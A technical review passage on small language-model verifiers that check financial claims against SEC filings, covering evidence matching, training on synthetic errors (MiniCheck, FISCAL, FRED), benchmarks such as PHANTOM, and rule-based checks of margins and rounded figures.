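Search returns several candidate passages, and a second model decides which are relevant to the claim. Guo and colleagues used a cross-encoder, a model that processes the claim and the passage together instead of encoding each one separately. They trained it on 8,400 financial examples and tested it on 840 others. In the next table only, precision is the share of proposed matches that were correct, and recall is the share of correct matches that the method found.

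| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top keyword result | 71.3% | 68.9% | 70.1% |
| Embedding similarity | 79.8% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| Cross-encoder, 1:1 training | 80.4% | 93.1% | 86.3% |
| Cross-encoder, 1:3 training | 88.6% | 85.9% | 87.2% |
| Cross-encoder, 1:5 training | 91.8% | 82.6% | 87.0% |

The training ratios appear to be matching pairs to non-matching pairs. With more non-matching examples, the model became less likely to label a pair as a match. Guo and colleagues chose 1:3 for its F1 of 87.2%, but the three F1 scores are within the margin of error of one another, so the choice of ratio is really between more wrong matches and more missed ones.

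Matching a claim to the wrong evidence can cause a false alarm or a missed error. Suppose the matcher pairs the claim that Acme's third-quarter gross margin was 45.2% with the second-quarter figure. If the claim is correct and the second-quarter margin was 44.1%, the verifier raises a false alarm. If the claim is wrong because the model that wrote it took 45.2% from the second quarter, the claim looks supported and the verifier misses the error. When the matcher finds no evidence, the outcome depends on how the system treats such claims.

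In Guo and colleagues' test, 11.4% of the matches the model proposed were wrong, and it missed 14.1% of the correct ones. They write that the F1 of 87.2% means about 13% misalignment in later steps, but F1 is not a success rate. F1 fell to 84.1% on unfamiliar material, 120 pairs from FinanceBench, a separate set of questions about SEC filings.

### When no evidence turns up

When the matcher finds no good candidate evidence for a claim, a verifier with two verdicts must still label the claim supported or unsupported. Guo and colleagues add a third verdict, "unverifiable", for these claims. Cho and colleagues make a similar distinction in their Korean benchmark, separating errors made despite sufficient evidence from fabrications made without it.

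The third verdict is useful because a reviewer can correct a contradicted figure from the filing but needs to search again for evidence on an unverifiable one. Both count as flags in the recall calculation.

In the following example, 900 of 1,000 claims are supported, 20 contradict the filing and 80 have no basis in it. The proportions of refuted and unverified claims are close to those in the investment memos described earlier. The search misses existing evidence for 10% of claims, and the verifier makes no mistakes when it has the evidence.

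| Rule for "no evidence found" | Caught errors | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat as supported | 18 | 82 | 0 | 18% | 100% |
| Treat as unsupported | 100 | 0 | 90 | 100% | 52.6% |
| Treat as unsupported, after a second search finds half the missing evidence | 100 | 0 | 45 | 100% | 69.0% |

If a checker accepts claims for which it finds no evidence, it misses nearly all the invented figures. Better searching would hardly help, because evidence for those figures does not exist. Flagging claims without evidence instead causes a false alarm whenever the search misses the evidence for a correct claim, but better searching reduces these false alarms. Guo and colleagues reject accepting such claims because that treats missing evidence as agreement, and their system searches again when it cannot verify a claim.

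A buyer can test whether a verifier follows the first rule by giving it ordinary claims with an empty or irrelevant document. The verifier should mark none of them as supported. Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025) used empty, irrelevant and degraded documents this way to test financial question-answering models in *Expect the Unexpected*.

### PHANTOM and the effect of long documents

Giving the verifier the whole filing would avoid the need to search for evidence, but a 10-K often exceeds 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), more than many small models can take in. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) compares two verifiers on long documents. The one with a limit of 8,000 tokens caught 6% of hallucinations, while the one with a limit of 32,000 caught 55%, largely because the shorter limit cut off most of the evidence.

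Models can overlook evidence even when it fits within the input limit. Earlier work cited in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models make the best use of material near the beginning or end of their input. But small models have improved at handling long inputs. In *FinDVer* (2024), which tests models on claims about financial documents, Qwen2-7B did much worse with full documents than with retrieved passages, but the gap was much smaller for its successor, Qwen2.5-7B.

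Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM*, built a benchmark to study these effects in SEC filings. According to Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, they proceeded in three steps:

1. They took passages of about 500 tokens from annual reports, reports of major events, mutual fund summaries and proxy statements, which inform shareholders before a vote.
2. Llama-3.3-70B wrote a faithful and a hallucinated answer to a question about each passage, and human experts validated a subset.
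3. They surrounded each passage with real filing text to make contexts of 2,000 to 30,000 tokens, with the evidence at the beginning, middle or end.

Detection became less accurate as the context grew. Thrift (2026), in *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, a review on an accounting software blog, adds that accuracy also depended on where the evidence appeared in the context, consistent with the earlier work on material in the middle. Thrift could not find how much accuracy fell at each length.

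On the short original passages, Thrift reports an F1 of 88.2% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and 91.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, though Llama had an advantage because it wrote the answers. Qwen-2.5-7B did only slightly better than guessing. A 7-billion-parameter model improved substantially after training on similar data, but neither Thrift nor Chen and colleagues give its score. This suggests that a small verifier needs financial training, but doesn't show how good it can become.

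Differences in answer length could also inflate scores on the benchmark. Chen and colleagues compared 15,443 pairs of answers and found that hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. No hallucinated answer had fewer than 28 words, while half the faithful ones had 25 or fewer. A program that flagged every answer of at least 28 words would therefore have caught every hallucination and wrongly flagged at most half of the faithful answers. Its F1 would have been at least 80% without using the filing.

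### Which types of error a detector misses

Chen and colleagues also generated new hallucinations of nine types from PHANTOM questions. They made 454 attempts at each type and used a separate check to confirm which answers were hallucinated. Of the 4,085 usable answers, 3,654 were hallucinations. They then tested a language model prompted to detect and classify the hallucinations.

| Type of hallucination | Confirmed cases | Missed |
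|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | 452 | 5.3% |
| Numerical | 400 | 6.8% |
| Temporal (wrong date or period) | 441 | 11.1% |
| Entity | 357 | 17.6% |
| Reasoning hallucination | 453 | 23.6% |
| Unsupported inference | 454 | 26.4% |
| Instruction drift | 396 | 28.5% |
| Reasoning errors | 400 | 38.2% |
| General PHANTOM style | 301 | 46.8% |

Changed numbers were among the easiest errors to catch, and faulty reasoning was among the hardest. A high score on altered figures may therefore be weak evidence that a detector can catch a wrong calculation or an unsupported conclusion. The individual rates should be read with some caution, because the paper reports that the detector missed 11.1% of temporal errors, but another table gives it 100% accuracy on them.

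For several types, the detector missed more hallucinations when the wording was further from the correct answer. This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' finding that values close to the truth are harder to catch, because a small change in wording can be a large change in value. For example, replacing $4.2 billion with $9.8 billion changes only two digits but more than doubles the amount.

Context length had no clear effect, with miss rates of 19% to 24% in each quarter of the length range. This result comes from a single detector, while PHANTOM's original tests covered many models, including weak ones, so both findings may be right.

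Overall, the detector gave the right yes-or-no verdict 80.2% of the time and named the right type for 44.7% of hallucinations. Chen and colleagues then changed the prompt so that the model decided whether an answer was hallucinated before choosing a type. The two figures rose to 95.6% and 56.1%.

These results are weak evidence of accuracy in use. Since 89.4% of the answers were hallucinated, flagging everything would have beaten the first detector and come within about six points of the second. The new prompt also included the correct answer, which a verifier does not have in practice. The type labels remained unreliable. Because only 57% of the answers labelled "numerical" belonged in that category, a firm should not use such labels to decide which flags to ignore.

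### Hedged wording, restated figures and damaged text

Some wrong verdicts come from the claim's wording or the source's condition. Guo and colleagues attribute 52% of their verifier's false alarms to hedged wording, such as "approximately" or "may". A splitter should keep these words, since "Acme may lose up to $200 million" and "Acme will lose $200 million" are different claims. To check "about $4 billion", the verifier also needs a rule for how far the true figure can be from $4 billion.

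Restated figures caused another 31% of the false alarms. A company may report 2023 revenue of $4.20 billion and revise it to $4.05 billion a year later. A claim of $4.20 billion then agrees with the first filing but conflicts with the second. When Guo and colleagues' system rewrites a claim, it uses the most recent filing and notes the conflict. It seems wise to show the reviewer both values and their filing dates, because the older figure is correct if the claim is about what the company originally reported. When three experts relabelled 200 of the test examples, they disagreed with GPT-4o on 12, and 9 of these involved hedged wording or restated figures.

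Scanned documents tend to cause misses. In Guo and colleagues' trial with analysts, the reported miss rate was 5.2% on filings with scanning errors or unusual formatting and 3.1% on the rest. Converting a digital PDF to text can also corrupt figures. Tamang and colleagues found interest rates of 11.00% that had become "1100", with the decimal point in the cell below. Such damage affected 3.0% of the rows with figures in the Gujarat report, though only 0.09% had a clear error of magnitude. A verifier that compares a correct claim with a damaged row will raise a false alarm, and improving the search won't prevent it. For SEC filings, the simplest remedy is to use the original web version and its XBRL data instead of a PDF copy.

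## How small verifiers work and how they are trained on financial errors

After a program matches a claim with its evidence, the verifier decides whether the evidence supports the claim. Most small verifiers are general language models that developers have trained further on examples of supported and unsupported claims. Labelled errors from real financial text are scarce, so developers usually create their own, and their choice of errors affects which ones the verifier catches.

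### From a claim and a document to a score

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Sharma and colleagues need only the first step. They give the model an instruction, the document and the claim, and the support score is the probability that its one-token answer is "yes":

s = P(yes | claim, document)

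With a threshold t, the verifier flags the claim if s < t.

One token is enough because the question has only two answers and the model processes the whole document and claim before answering. The token's probability is more useful than the word alone because it separates claims that barely pass from those that pass easily. However, a single token leaves no room for an explanation or a written calculation.

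The 770-million-parameter model in *MiniCheck* works the same way, except that its token for a supported claim is "1". *MiniCheck* assumes that a single document is enough to support each claim. Some financial claims need more than one, such as a claim about revenue growth from 2023 to 2024 when each year's revenue is in a separate filing. The paper suggests joining the documents into one input in such cases, though its own tests did not require this.

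In training, the model sees many examples with known answers. Sharma and colleagues use this loss for each one:

loss = −log P(correct answer | claim, document)

If the correct answer is "yes", a model that gives it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, while a model that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss, so confident mistakes have the largest effect.

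### MiniCheck's training examples

MiniCheck's developers wanted examples that force a verifier to combine several sentences and check every part of a claim. One of their two methods starts from about 400 claims in Wikipedia, including one about migrants staying at a stadium in Tijuana:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts, such as "The Tijuana Stadium has a capacity of 3,000."
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. Here, the stadium used to hold 1,500 people, and renovations doubled its capacity.
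3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences, so the document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document that leaves out one sentence, such as the one about the renovations. The 3,000 figure now has no support.
5. The developers combine the facts into shorter claims and pair them with the documents. The second document still supports a claim about the number of migrants, but not one about the stadium's capacity.

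A document often still supported the claim after a sentence was left out. The developers used GPT-4 to check the documents from step 4 and discarded the 53% that still supported the claim.

The other method starts from about 300 news articles. GPT-4 summarizes each third of an article in one sentence. The developers then delete sentences from the article one at a time, and GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary still have support.

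Together, the two methods produced about 14,000 examples. The developers added 21,000 from ANLI, an existing set of difficult inference problems. They trained on the news-based examples last, which gave better results than mixing all the data, perhaps because people wrote the news articles.

Training on the synthetic examples raised the verifier's balanced accuracy from 59.9% to 74.7% on text written mostly by language models and labelled by humans. It did so even though many of the synthetic examples had wrong labels. In a sample of 80, about one label in five disagreed with the consensus of three human annotators. The annotators' own first judgements disagreed with that consensus 12% to 15% of the time.

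### How FISCAL adds financial errors

Sharma and colleagues started from a later, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck and trained it further on financial examples. Their method, FISCAL, has six steps:

1. They took evidence passages from FinanceBench, the set of questions about SEC filings.
2. Qwen3-32B, an open language model, extracted numerical claims from the passages. Two other models judged whether each claim stated a single fact, and the researchers kept it only if both agreed that it did.
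3. Six programs, called modules, turned each claim and its document into new supported and unsupported examples.
4. Two model judges checked the labels. The researchers again kept only the examples on which both agreed.
5. This left 14,304 examples for training, 1,792 for evaluation during development and 1,784 for the final test.
6. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on the training examples.

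One of their claims is that Kraft Heinz had other non-current assets of $2,100 million on December 28, 2019. The table shows this claim at each of the six modules. The inserted conflict comes from the FISCAL data, and the other examples are illustrations based on the module descriptions.

| Module | Change | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The claim becomes "At December 28, 2019, Kraft Heinz reported $2,100 million of other non-current assets" | Supported |
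| Summary | A short summary that includes the $2,100 million replaces the balance sheet | Supported |
| Inserted conflict | The balance sheet still shows $2,100 million, but a new sentence gives an adjusted figure of $2,050 million | Unsupported |
| Removed fact | The row for other non-current assets disappears | Unsupported |
| Altered value | The figure in the balance sheet becomes $2,010 million | Unsupported |
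| Wrong attribution | The $2,100 million moves to the 2018 column | Unsupported |

Before the extra training, the verifier passed the claim despite the inserted conflict. Afterwards it flagged the claim.

This example also shows how hard it is to produce correct labels. Removing the row does not remove all the evidence, because a reader can still subtract the other assets on the balance sheet ($99,350 million) from total assets ($101,450 million) to get $2,100 million. The reader could therefore call the claim supported, unless the module also changed the total.

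The inserted conflict resembles a restated figure, and restated figures were a common cause of false alarms for Guo and colleagues. A verifier trained on such examples may learn to flag any figure that a company later revised, even when the claim is about the amount originally reported.

For the last step, Sharma and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which makes fine-tuning much cheaper. A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to it, the product of two much smaller matrices:

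new W = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. Training changes only B and A. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W.

### What each module contributed

Sharma and colleagues also trained six versions of the verifier, each without one module. They treat "supported" as the positive class, so the table converts their results. The published percentages correspond exactly to 892 supported and 892 unsupported test claims, so the counts can be recovered.

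| Module left out | Misses | False alarms | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 134 | 88.3% | 15.0% |
| Paraphrase | 50 | 419 | 94.4% | 47.0% |
| Summary | 79 | 183 | 91.1% | 20.5% |
| Inserted conflict | 183 | 135 | 79.5% | 15.1% |
| Removed fact | 98 | 144 | 89.0% | 16.1% |
| Altered value | 90 | 147 | 89.9% | 16.5% |
| Wrong attribution | 168 | 101 | 81.2% | 11.3% |

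When trained without paraphrases, the verifier flagged nearly half of the supported claims. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the loss of varied wording. But the paraphrase and summary modules are the two that produce supported examples. Unless the researchers rebalanced the data, removing either one raised the share of unsupported examples, which could by itself have made the verifier flag more claims.

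Inserted conflicts and wrong attributions did the most to prevent missed errors. Without this module, the share of errors caught fell from 88.3% to 81.2%. Sharma and colleagues report that recall was highest without it, but that figure is the recall of supported claims. Wrong attributions are especially relevant because current models make similar errors, attaching the right number to the wrong account.

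Surprisingly, leaving out altered values slightly reduced the number of misses. Inserted conflicts also contain wrong values, so the verifier probably still had enough examples of mismatched numbers. The change is also small enough to be due to chance. The same six modules produced the test set, so these results do not show how much each module helps with errors in real summaries.

### Marking and correcting the wrong words

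A yes-or-no verdict does not show a reviewer which part of a claim is wrong. In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) trained models to mark and correct the wrong words. They started with answers from FinQA and TAT-QA, two public sets of questions about financial reports, and had language models insert errors. Tags recorded the original words, the new words and the type of error: numerical, temporal, entity, relation, contradictory or unverifiable. A relation error might replace "increased" with "decreased".

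One answer gave Entergy Louisiana's annual interest expense on bonds due in September 2018. The altered version changed the date to August 2008 and added an invented sentence about how the company spent the proceeds. During training, the model receives the altered answer without tags, together with the source, and has to mark the wrong date, correct it and label the invented sentence as unverifiable.

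The table shows results for models trained on the larger of two datasets, which has 36,000 examples. OpenAI's o3 had no extra training. An error is the positive class.

| Model | F1, any error | F1, numerical errors | Precision, numerical errors | Recall, numerical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) | 88.3% | 51.1% | 46.6% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-4B (4 billion) | 89.7% | 48.2% | 50.0% | 46.6% |
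| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 97.5% | 86.0% | 94.2% | 79.0% |
| o3 | 90.3% | 52.2% | 37.2% | 87.1% |

The two small models were good at recognising that an answer contained an error but poor at identifying numerical errors. Some of this gap may come from the models confusing error types, since a wrong year could count as numerical or temporal. Phi-4-mini's F1 on numerical errors was only 29.1% with 8,000 training examples, and it improved with more data.

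Tan and colleagues also used GPT-4 Turbo to score the corrected answers for factual accuracy. Phi-4-mini's corrections raised the score from 40.1 to 78.4, while the 14-billion-parameter model reached 91.4. A small model's corrections could help a reviewer find the problem, but applying them automatically would be risky.

### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small model learns to reproduce the output of a larger one. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to label 3,200 financial examples, of which only 300 came from a set with deliberately invented errors. After a second pass to check the labels, they discarded the 8.4% of examples on which the two passes disagreed.

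They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to split answers into claims, match the claims with evidence and give verdicts. These tasks had weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in the training loss. The loss uses the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the small model's probabilities q are from the larger model's probabilities p:

divergence = Σ q(x) × log(q(x) / p(x))

The sum runs over the possible outputs x. It becomes large when an output has a high probability under the small model but a low probability under the larger model. Training took eight hours on four A100 graphics cards.

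Guo and colleagues tried three sizes of model:

| Verifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 82.1% |
| 3 billion parameters | 87.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% |

More training data made less difference. Halving the number of examples to 1,600 reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 to 88.6%, and doubling it to 6,400 raised F1 only to 92.1%.

The 8-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o differed only slightly in F1, but the smaller model missed more than twice as many errors (9.8% against 4.1%). Its recall was 90.2%, compared with 95.9% for GPT-4o.

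The savings are still considerable for a firm that checks many documents. Guo and colleagues describe a workload of 25,000 queries a day, which would cost $75 a day with the small model and $1,175 with GPT-4o at their reported costs of $0.003 and $0.047 per query. Using a cheaper graphics card, the A10G, reduced the small model's cost to $0.002 per query but raised the system's 95th-percentile response time from 3.8 seconds to 5.9, compared with 8.2 seconds for GPT-4o. The difference in speed is much smaller for a whole query than for a single verdict because the system also has to search for evidence and sometimes rewrite claims.

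### Explaining the verdict first

*ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write a short explanation before its verdict. The training examples came from LLM-AggreFact, the collection of human-labelled claims that MiniCheck's developers assembled for testing. GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation and a verdict for each of about 30,400 examples, and the researchers kept the 24,100 whose verdict matched the human label.

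They tested the model on other claims from LLM-AggreFact and on claims based on school math problems. They made two claims from each problem, one with the right answer and one with a plausible wrong answer, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Verifier | Balanced accuracy, LLM-AggreFact | Accuracy, arithmetic claims |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 77.4% | 51.3% |
| 1 billion, verdict only | 57.5% | 49.4% |
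| 1 billion, explanation first | 78.1% | 52.2% |
| 1 billion, explanation first, with added science and arithmetic examples | 79.2% | 61.0% |

The apparent 20.6-point gain in balanced accuracy from explanations probably overstates their value. On a separate test of scientific claims, the verdict-only model scored 21.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so its training or scoring may have been faulty. MiniCheck's 770-million-parameter model scored 74.7% on an earlier version of LLM-AggreFact without writing explanations. The comparison with the larger MiniCheck model also favours Rao and colleagues, who trained their model on examples from the same collection as the test.

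Accuracy was highest when the model's explanations were of medium length. With very short explanations, the model tended to accept claims that shared words with the document, and with very long ones it rejected more supported claims. Long explanations may be more common for harder claims, so forcing the model to write less might not help.

On arithmetic, which matters more for financial text, the model did barely better than guessing before the extra training, even though it could write out its reasoning. Adding 398 arithmetic examples and 614 scientific ones raised its accuracy to only 61.0%. A verifier of this size should not be the only check on a margin or growth rate when a program can do the calculation.

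### Training on changed numbers

Training on ordinary examples can make a verifier worse at noticing a changed number. Aarnes and Setty tested this in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) using QuanTemp, a collection of real numerical claims and the evidence for or against them. They changed the numbers in true claims to make the claims false, then fine-tuned Qwen3 models on either the original claims alone or a mixture of original and changed claims.

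The table shows the share of the newly false claims that each model rejected, which is its recall on these errors.

| Change | Untuned, 32 billion parameters | 8 billion, original claims only | 0.6 billion, with changed claims | 8 billion, with changed claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in words: "3.5%" to "thirty-five percent" | 78.9% | 7.4% | 76.9% | 96.3% |
| Approximate: "50 years" to "about 5 years" | 88.6% | 8.6% | 87.1% | 95.7% |
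| Range: "30 million" to "10–15 million" | 86.7% | 9.5% | 78.9% | 95.8% |
| Random: "12 points" to "47 points" | 86.4% | 12.5% | 95.4% | 99.5% |
| Negated: "5%" to "-5%" | 36.0% | 7.7% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Masked: "3.5%" to "####" | 16.2% | 5.6% | 99.5% | 100% |

The model trained only on original claims accepted 95.8% of the unaltered true claims, but it also accepted nearly all of them after their numbers were changed. Aarnes and Setty conclude that it had learned to confirm a claim's wording without checking the number against the evidence. Its training data included no true claims with only the number changed. Adding such examples raised recall to about 96% or more for every type of change.

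The 0.6-billion-parameter model beat the untuned 32-billion-parameter one on negated and masked numbers, the hardest cases for untuned models. On average, it rejected 88.4% of the false claims, and the larger model rejected 67.9%. Much of that lead comes from masked numbers, an odd kind of error because the claim no longer states a figure. Without them, the lead shrinks from about 20 points to roughly 4, and the larger model does better on three of the five remaining types.

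Training on changed claims also made the 8-billion-parameter model wrongly reject more true claims with reworded numbers than training only on original claims did. Aarnes and Setty tested this by rewriting numbers in true claims without making them false, for example by changing "3.5%" to "three point five percent". The model trained only on original claims wrongly rejected 4.2% of these, compared with 8.6% for the one trained on changed claims and 15.1% for the untuned model.

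The mix of changes in the training data also matters. A model trained on original claims and random replacements caught 97.7% of random errors, but it rejected 82% of true claims that gave a range. It had apparently learned to reject unfamiliar numbers. Developers can reduce this problem by including harmless format changes alongside the errors.

### Do invented errors prepare a verifier for real ones?

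The main objection to these methods is that a verifier may learn to recognize patterns in how the errors were written, not the errors themselves. Chen and colleagues found such a pattern in PHANTOM, where the hallucinated answers were about twice as long as the faithful ones.

FISCAL's design could have a similar weakness. All four of its error modules edit the document, while its supported examples use the original document or a summary, so a model might predict many labels from the document alone. Two published examples of inserted conflicts add a sentence about an adjustment in the middle of a balance sheet, where a real filing would not normally have one. In use, the filing is genuine and the error is in the claim, so a verifier that relied on signs of editing would miss it. MiniCheck's examples make this shortcut harder to learn because the same document can appear with both supported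 and unsupported claims.

Some evidence suggests that FISCAL's verifier does not depend on this shortcut. On FinDVer, which uses claims about real financial documents, the published results imply that it flagged about 93% of unsupported claims. However, the base verifier flagged the same share before FISCAL training, so the training reduced false alarms on this test but did not help the verifier catch more errors.

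MiniCheck's developers found that the way training errors are created affects how well a model detects errors. In a simpler version of their method, they had GPT-4 write errors directly into summary sentences. A model trained on 7,000 of these examples did worse than guessing on test examples that required combining sentences. That test used the developers' own synthetic data, which favours their full method, but the full method also improved results on human-labelled errors.

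One of Aarnes and Setty's two arguments that their models learned to compare quantities is that some skills transferred to types of change the model had not seen in training. A model trained without random replacements still caught 94.0% of them. But a model trained without masked numbers caught only 13.4% of those, and one trained without numbers written in words caught 62.0%.

Their other argument is that training helped most with small changes. Accuracy rose by 7.5 points for numbers within 10% of the original, compared with 2.9 points for numbers that differed by more than 100%. They argue that a model that merely recognised signs of editing should improve evenly or do best on obvious changes. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the untuned model already got 96.7% of the largest changes right and had little room to improve. Training removed a larger share of its errors on the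 largest changes (about 88%) than on the small ones (about 62%).

A test with real edits gives the strongest support for the objection. The VitaminC dataset pairs claims with Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit. Aarnes and Setty selected cases where an editor had changed a number, so the evidence changed while the claim stayed the same. The table compares 8-billion-parameter models on these cases and on QuanTemp.

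| Training data | Accuracy, VitaminC | Accuracy, QuanTemp |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 91.0% | Not given for this comparison |
| QuanTemp, with changed claims | 78.4% | 97.5% |
| VitaminC, with changed evidence | 98.1% | 80.9% |
| Both | 98.3% | 98.2% |

Training on changed claims made the model worse at handling changed evidence. It accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a claim that a film had grossed "more than $25 million". It had apparently learned to check whether two numbers were close, which worked for the invented errors but not for a claim that a number was above or below a limit. The same mistake could matter in finance, such as when a loan agreement requires a company to keep its debt below a certain multiple of earnings.

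The model trained on both datasets did well on both tests, so the weakness came from the choice of training examples, not the model's size. FISCAL changes the evidence in all its error examples, so adding examples with errors in the claim would be a sensible improvement. Aarnes and Setty did not test financial documents or tables, so developers would need to check whether the benefit carries over to them.

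A verifier can also overfit to the model that wrote its training text. Guo and colleagues' verifier caught 90.2% of errors in answers by GPT-4o, but 86.8% in answers by Llama-3-70B and 85.2% in answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. F1 fell by 1.8 points on calculated figures and by 5.2 points on comparisons, which models phrase in more varied ways. The researchers recommend adding a few hundred examples written by each new model.

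Filtering may make training examples too easy. Sharma and colleagues kept only examples on which two model judges agreed, and Rao and colleagues discarded the 21% of examples where GPT-4o-mini's label differed from the human label. This removes some wrong labels, but it probably also removes difficult cases, such as hedged claims and restated figures.

Invented errors are useful, since MiniCheck's synthetic examples greatly improved its results on human-labelled text. But the verifier may learn only the kinds of error its developers thought to include. Developers can look for obvious giveaways in the documents by training a simple model to predict the labels without seeing the claims. If it does much better than guessing, they should pair each document with both supported and unsupported claims. They should also keep a set of real errors from the summariser they plan to check and use it only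 for testing.

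## Checking figures and arithmetic with fixed rules

A model may state that a company's gross margin was 62.4% when the filing contains no such figure. Gross margin is gross profit divided by revenue, and a filing may give only those two amounts. A verifier trained on text learns to judge whether a passage states or implies a claim. To check the 62.4% claim, it would have to find both amounts, divide them and compare the result before producing its one-word answer.

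Guo and colleagues report that general text classifiers fail on margins and ratios even when they receive the right passage. Rao and colleagues' small models barely beat guessing on arithmetic, which they attribute to training data that mostly teaches models to compare texts.

A program can do the division exactly. The hard part is choosing which figures to divide.

### One margin, worked through

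In fiscal 2025, Apple reported revenue of $416,161 million and a cost of goods sold of $220,960 million.

gross profit = 416,161 − 220,960 = 195,201

gross margin = 195,201 / 416,161 = 46.905%

A summary could correctly give the calculated value as 46.9% or 47%, but not as 46.7%. A simple rule is to accept a figure if the calculated value is within half a unit of the figure's last digit. "46.9%" then covers 46.85% to 46.95%, and "47%" covers 46.5% to 47.5%. The calculated value is in both ranges, but "47.0%" would be wrong because it is more precise and its narrower range excludes the value.

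Existing systems use other tolerances. Guo and colleagues allow a difference of 0.5% on calculated figures. *VeriFin* allows half a unit in the last digit that the filing reports. Guan and colleagues allow 0.01% in the formula checks of their system, FinVerify. The table applies each rule literally to Apple's operating expenses for the same year, $62,151 million.

| Claim | Correct? | Half the filing's last digit | 0.01% | 0.5% | Half the claim's last digit |
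|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $62,151 million | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| $62.2 billion | Yes | Flag | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| $62 billion | Yes | Flag | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| $62.4 billion | No | Flag | Flag | Pass | Flag |

Only the rule based on the claim's own digits gets all four right. The two tightest rules suit tests where models answer in millions, but they would raise false alarms on ordinary summaries. The 0.5% rule accepts an error of $249 million.

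Guo and colleagues report that tolerance rules catch 89% of errors within 5% of the true value but raise the false-alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points.

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes that each application declare which matching rule it uses. The options are an exact match, a match after rounding, a match after changing the scale (such as thousands to units), and a looser match that applies only if the text contains a word such as "about". The choice of rule can change the result. If official growth was 5.7%, "6%" fails an exact match but passes a match after rounding to whole numbers.

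### When correct figures do not add up

Rounding the inputs can also make a correct sum look wrong. XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1* (2022) gives a balance sheet with debtors of €12.1 million, cash of €45.4 million and current assets of €57.6 million. The first two add up to €57.5 million, but all three figures are correctly rounded from exact amounts that do add up.

The remedy is to treat each figure as a range. Debtors lie between 12.05 and 12.15 and cash between 45.35 and 45.45, so their sum lies between 57.40 and 57.60. The reported total lies between 57.55 and 57.65, which overlaps that range, so the figures are consistent. A program that added the rounded inputs and allowed only half a unit of difference would have flagged the total. The program must also account for whether the company rounds to the nearest digit or cuts digits off. According to later guidance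 from XBRL International, users may have to select the method themselves.

Ranges matter most when a claim concerns a small difference between large amounts. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, operating income rose from $10.8 billion to $12.1 billion and revenue from $49.1 billion to $52.3 billion. They count a claimed margin improvement of 1.2 percentage points as an error because the calculation gives 1.1. But because the inputs are rounded, the true improvement could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.4 points, so 1.2 could be correct. A program should use the most precise values available, which are often the tagged ones.

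### Rebuilding the formula from the claim

Guo and colleagues' system handles calculated figures in three steps:

1. It identifies the formula that the claim implies, using a library of 47 templates. "Gross margin" leads to gross profit divided by revenue.
2. It finds the inputs in table cells.
3. It calculates the result and compares it with the claim.

In a test on 200 calculated claims, the system caught all of the errors. FActScore, an older general-purpose method that splits text into claims and checks each one, caught 57% of them.

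They acknowledge that the two systems differ in how they split text, match evidence and choose a check for each type of claim, as well as in whether they recalculate. The 200 claims may also have been easy, since the system's F1 was 98.5% on them but 90.2% on calculated claims in the full dataset. In the trial with analysts, 56% of the 27 reported misses involved calculated figures whose inputs lay outside the text the search had returned, so the system could not recalculate them.

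In a cleaner test, removing only the sorting of claims by type raised the share of hallucinated claims left in the system's final answers from 3.6% to 7.2% on FinQA and from 4.9% to 11.7% on FinanceBench. This supports choosing the check according to the type of claim, but it does not show how much recalculation alone helps.

### VeriFin: inputs and formula from independent sources

Recalculating can confirm a wrong figure if the program uses the same wrong formula as the model that wrote the claim. In one example from FinVerify's results, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave Texas Instruments' total current assets for fiscal 2025 as $8,946 million. When FinVerify had the same model reconstruct the calculation, it added four items and got the same amount, leaving out $4,804 million of inventory. FinVerify caught the error only because the company's filing lists five components, which total $13,750 million.

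VeriFin is built to avoid this trap. It treats the answer as untrusted and establishes the calculation without it:

1. A search collects passages and table rows from the one relevant filing.
2. A language model reads the question and this evidence, then proposes the measure, period, unit, inputs and formula.
3. A program ties each input to a tagged XBRL fact with the right concept, period and unit. It takes the value from the tagged fact, even if the language model read a different number.
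4. The program accepts the formula only from a source independent of the answer. This can be an operation stated in the question, the filing's own list of which items add up to which totals, a registry of standard definitions, or a definition in the filing's text.
5. Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, compares the result with the answer.

One test question asks for Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025, with the total hidden from the table. The filing lists two components, research and development (R) and selling, general and administrative expenses (S). In millions of dollars, the conditions are:

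R = 34,550

S = 27,601

total = R + S = 62,151

|total − answer| ≤ 0.5

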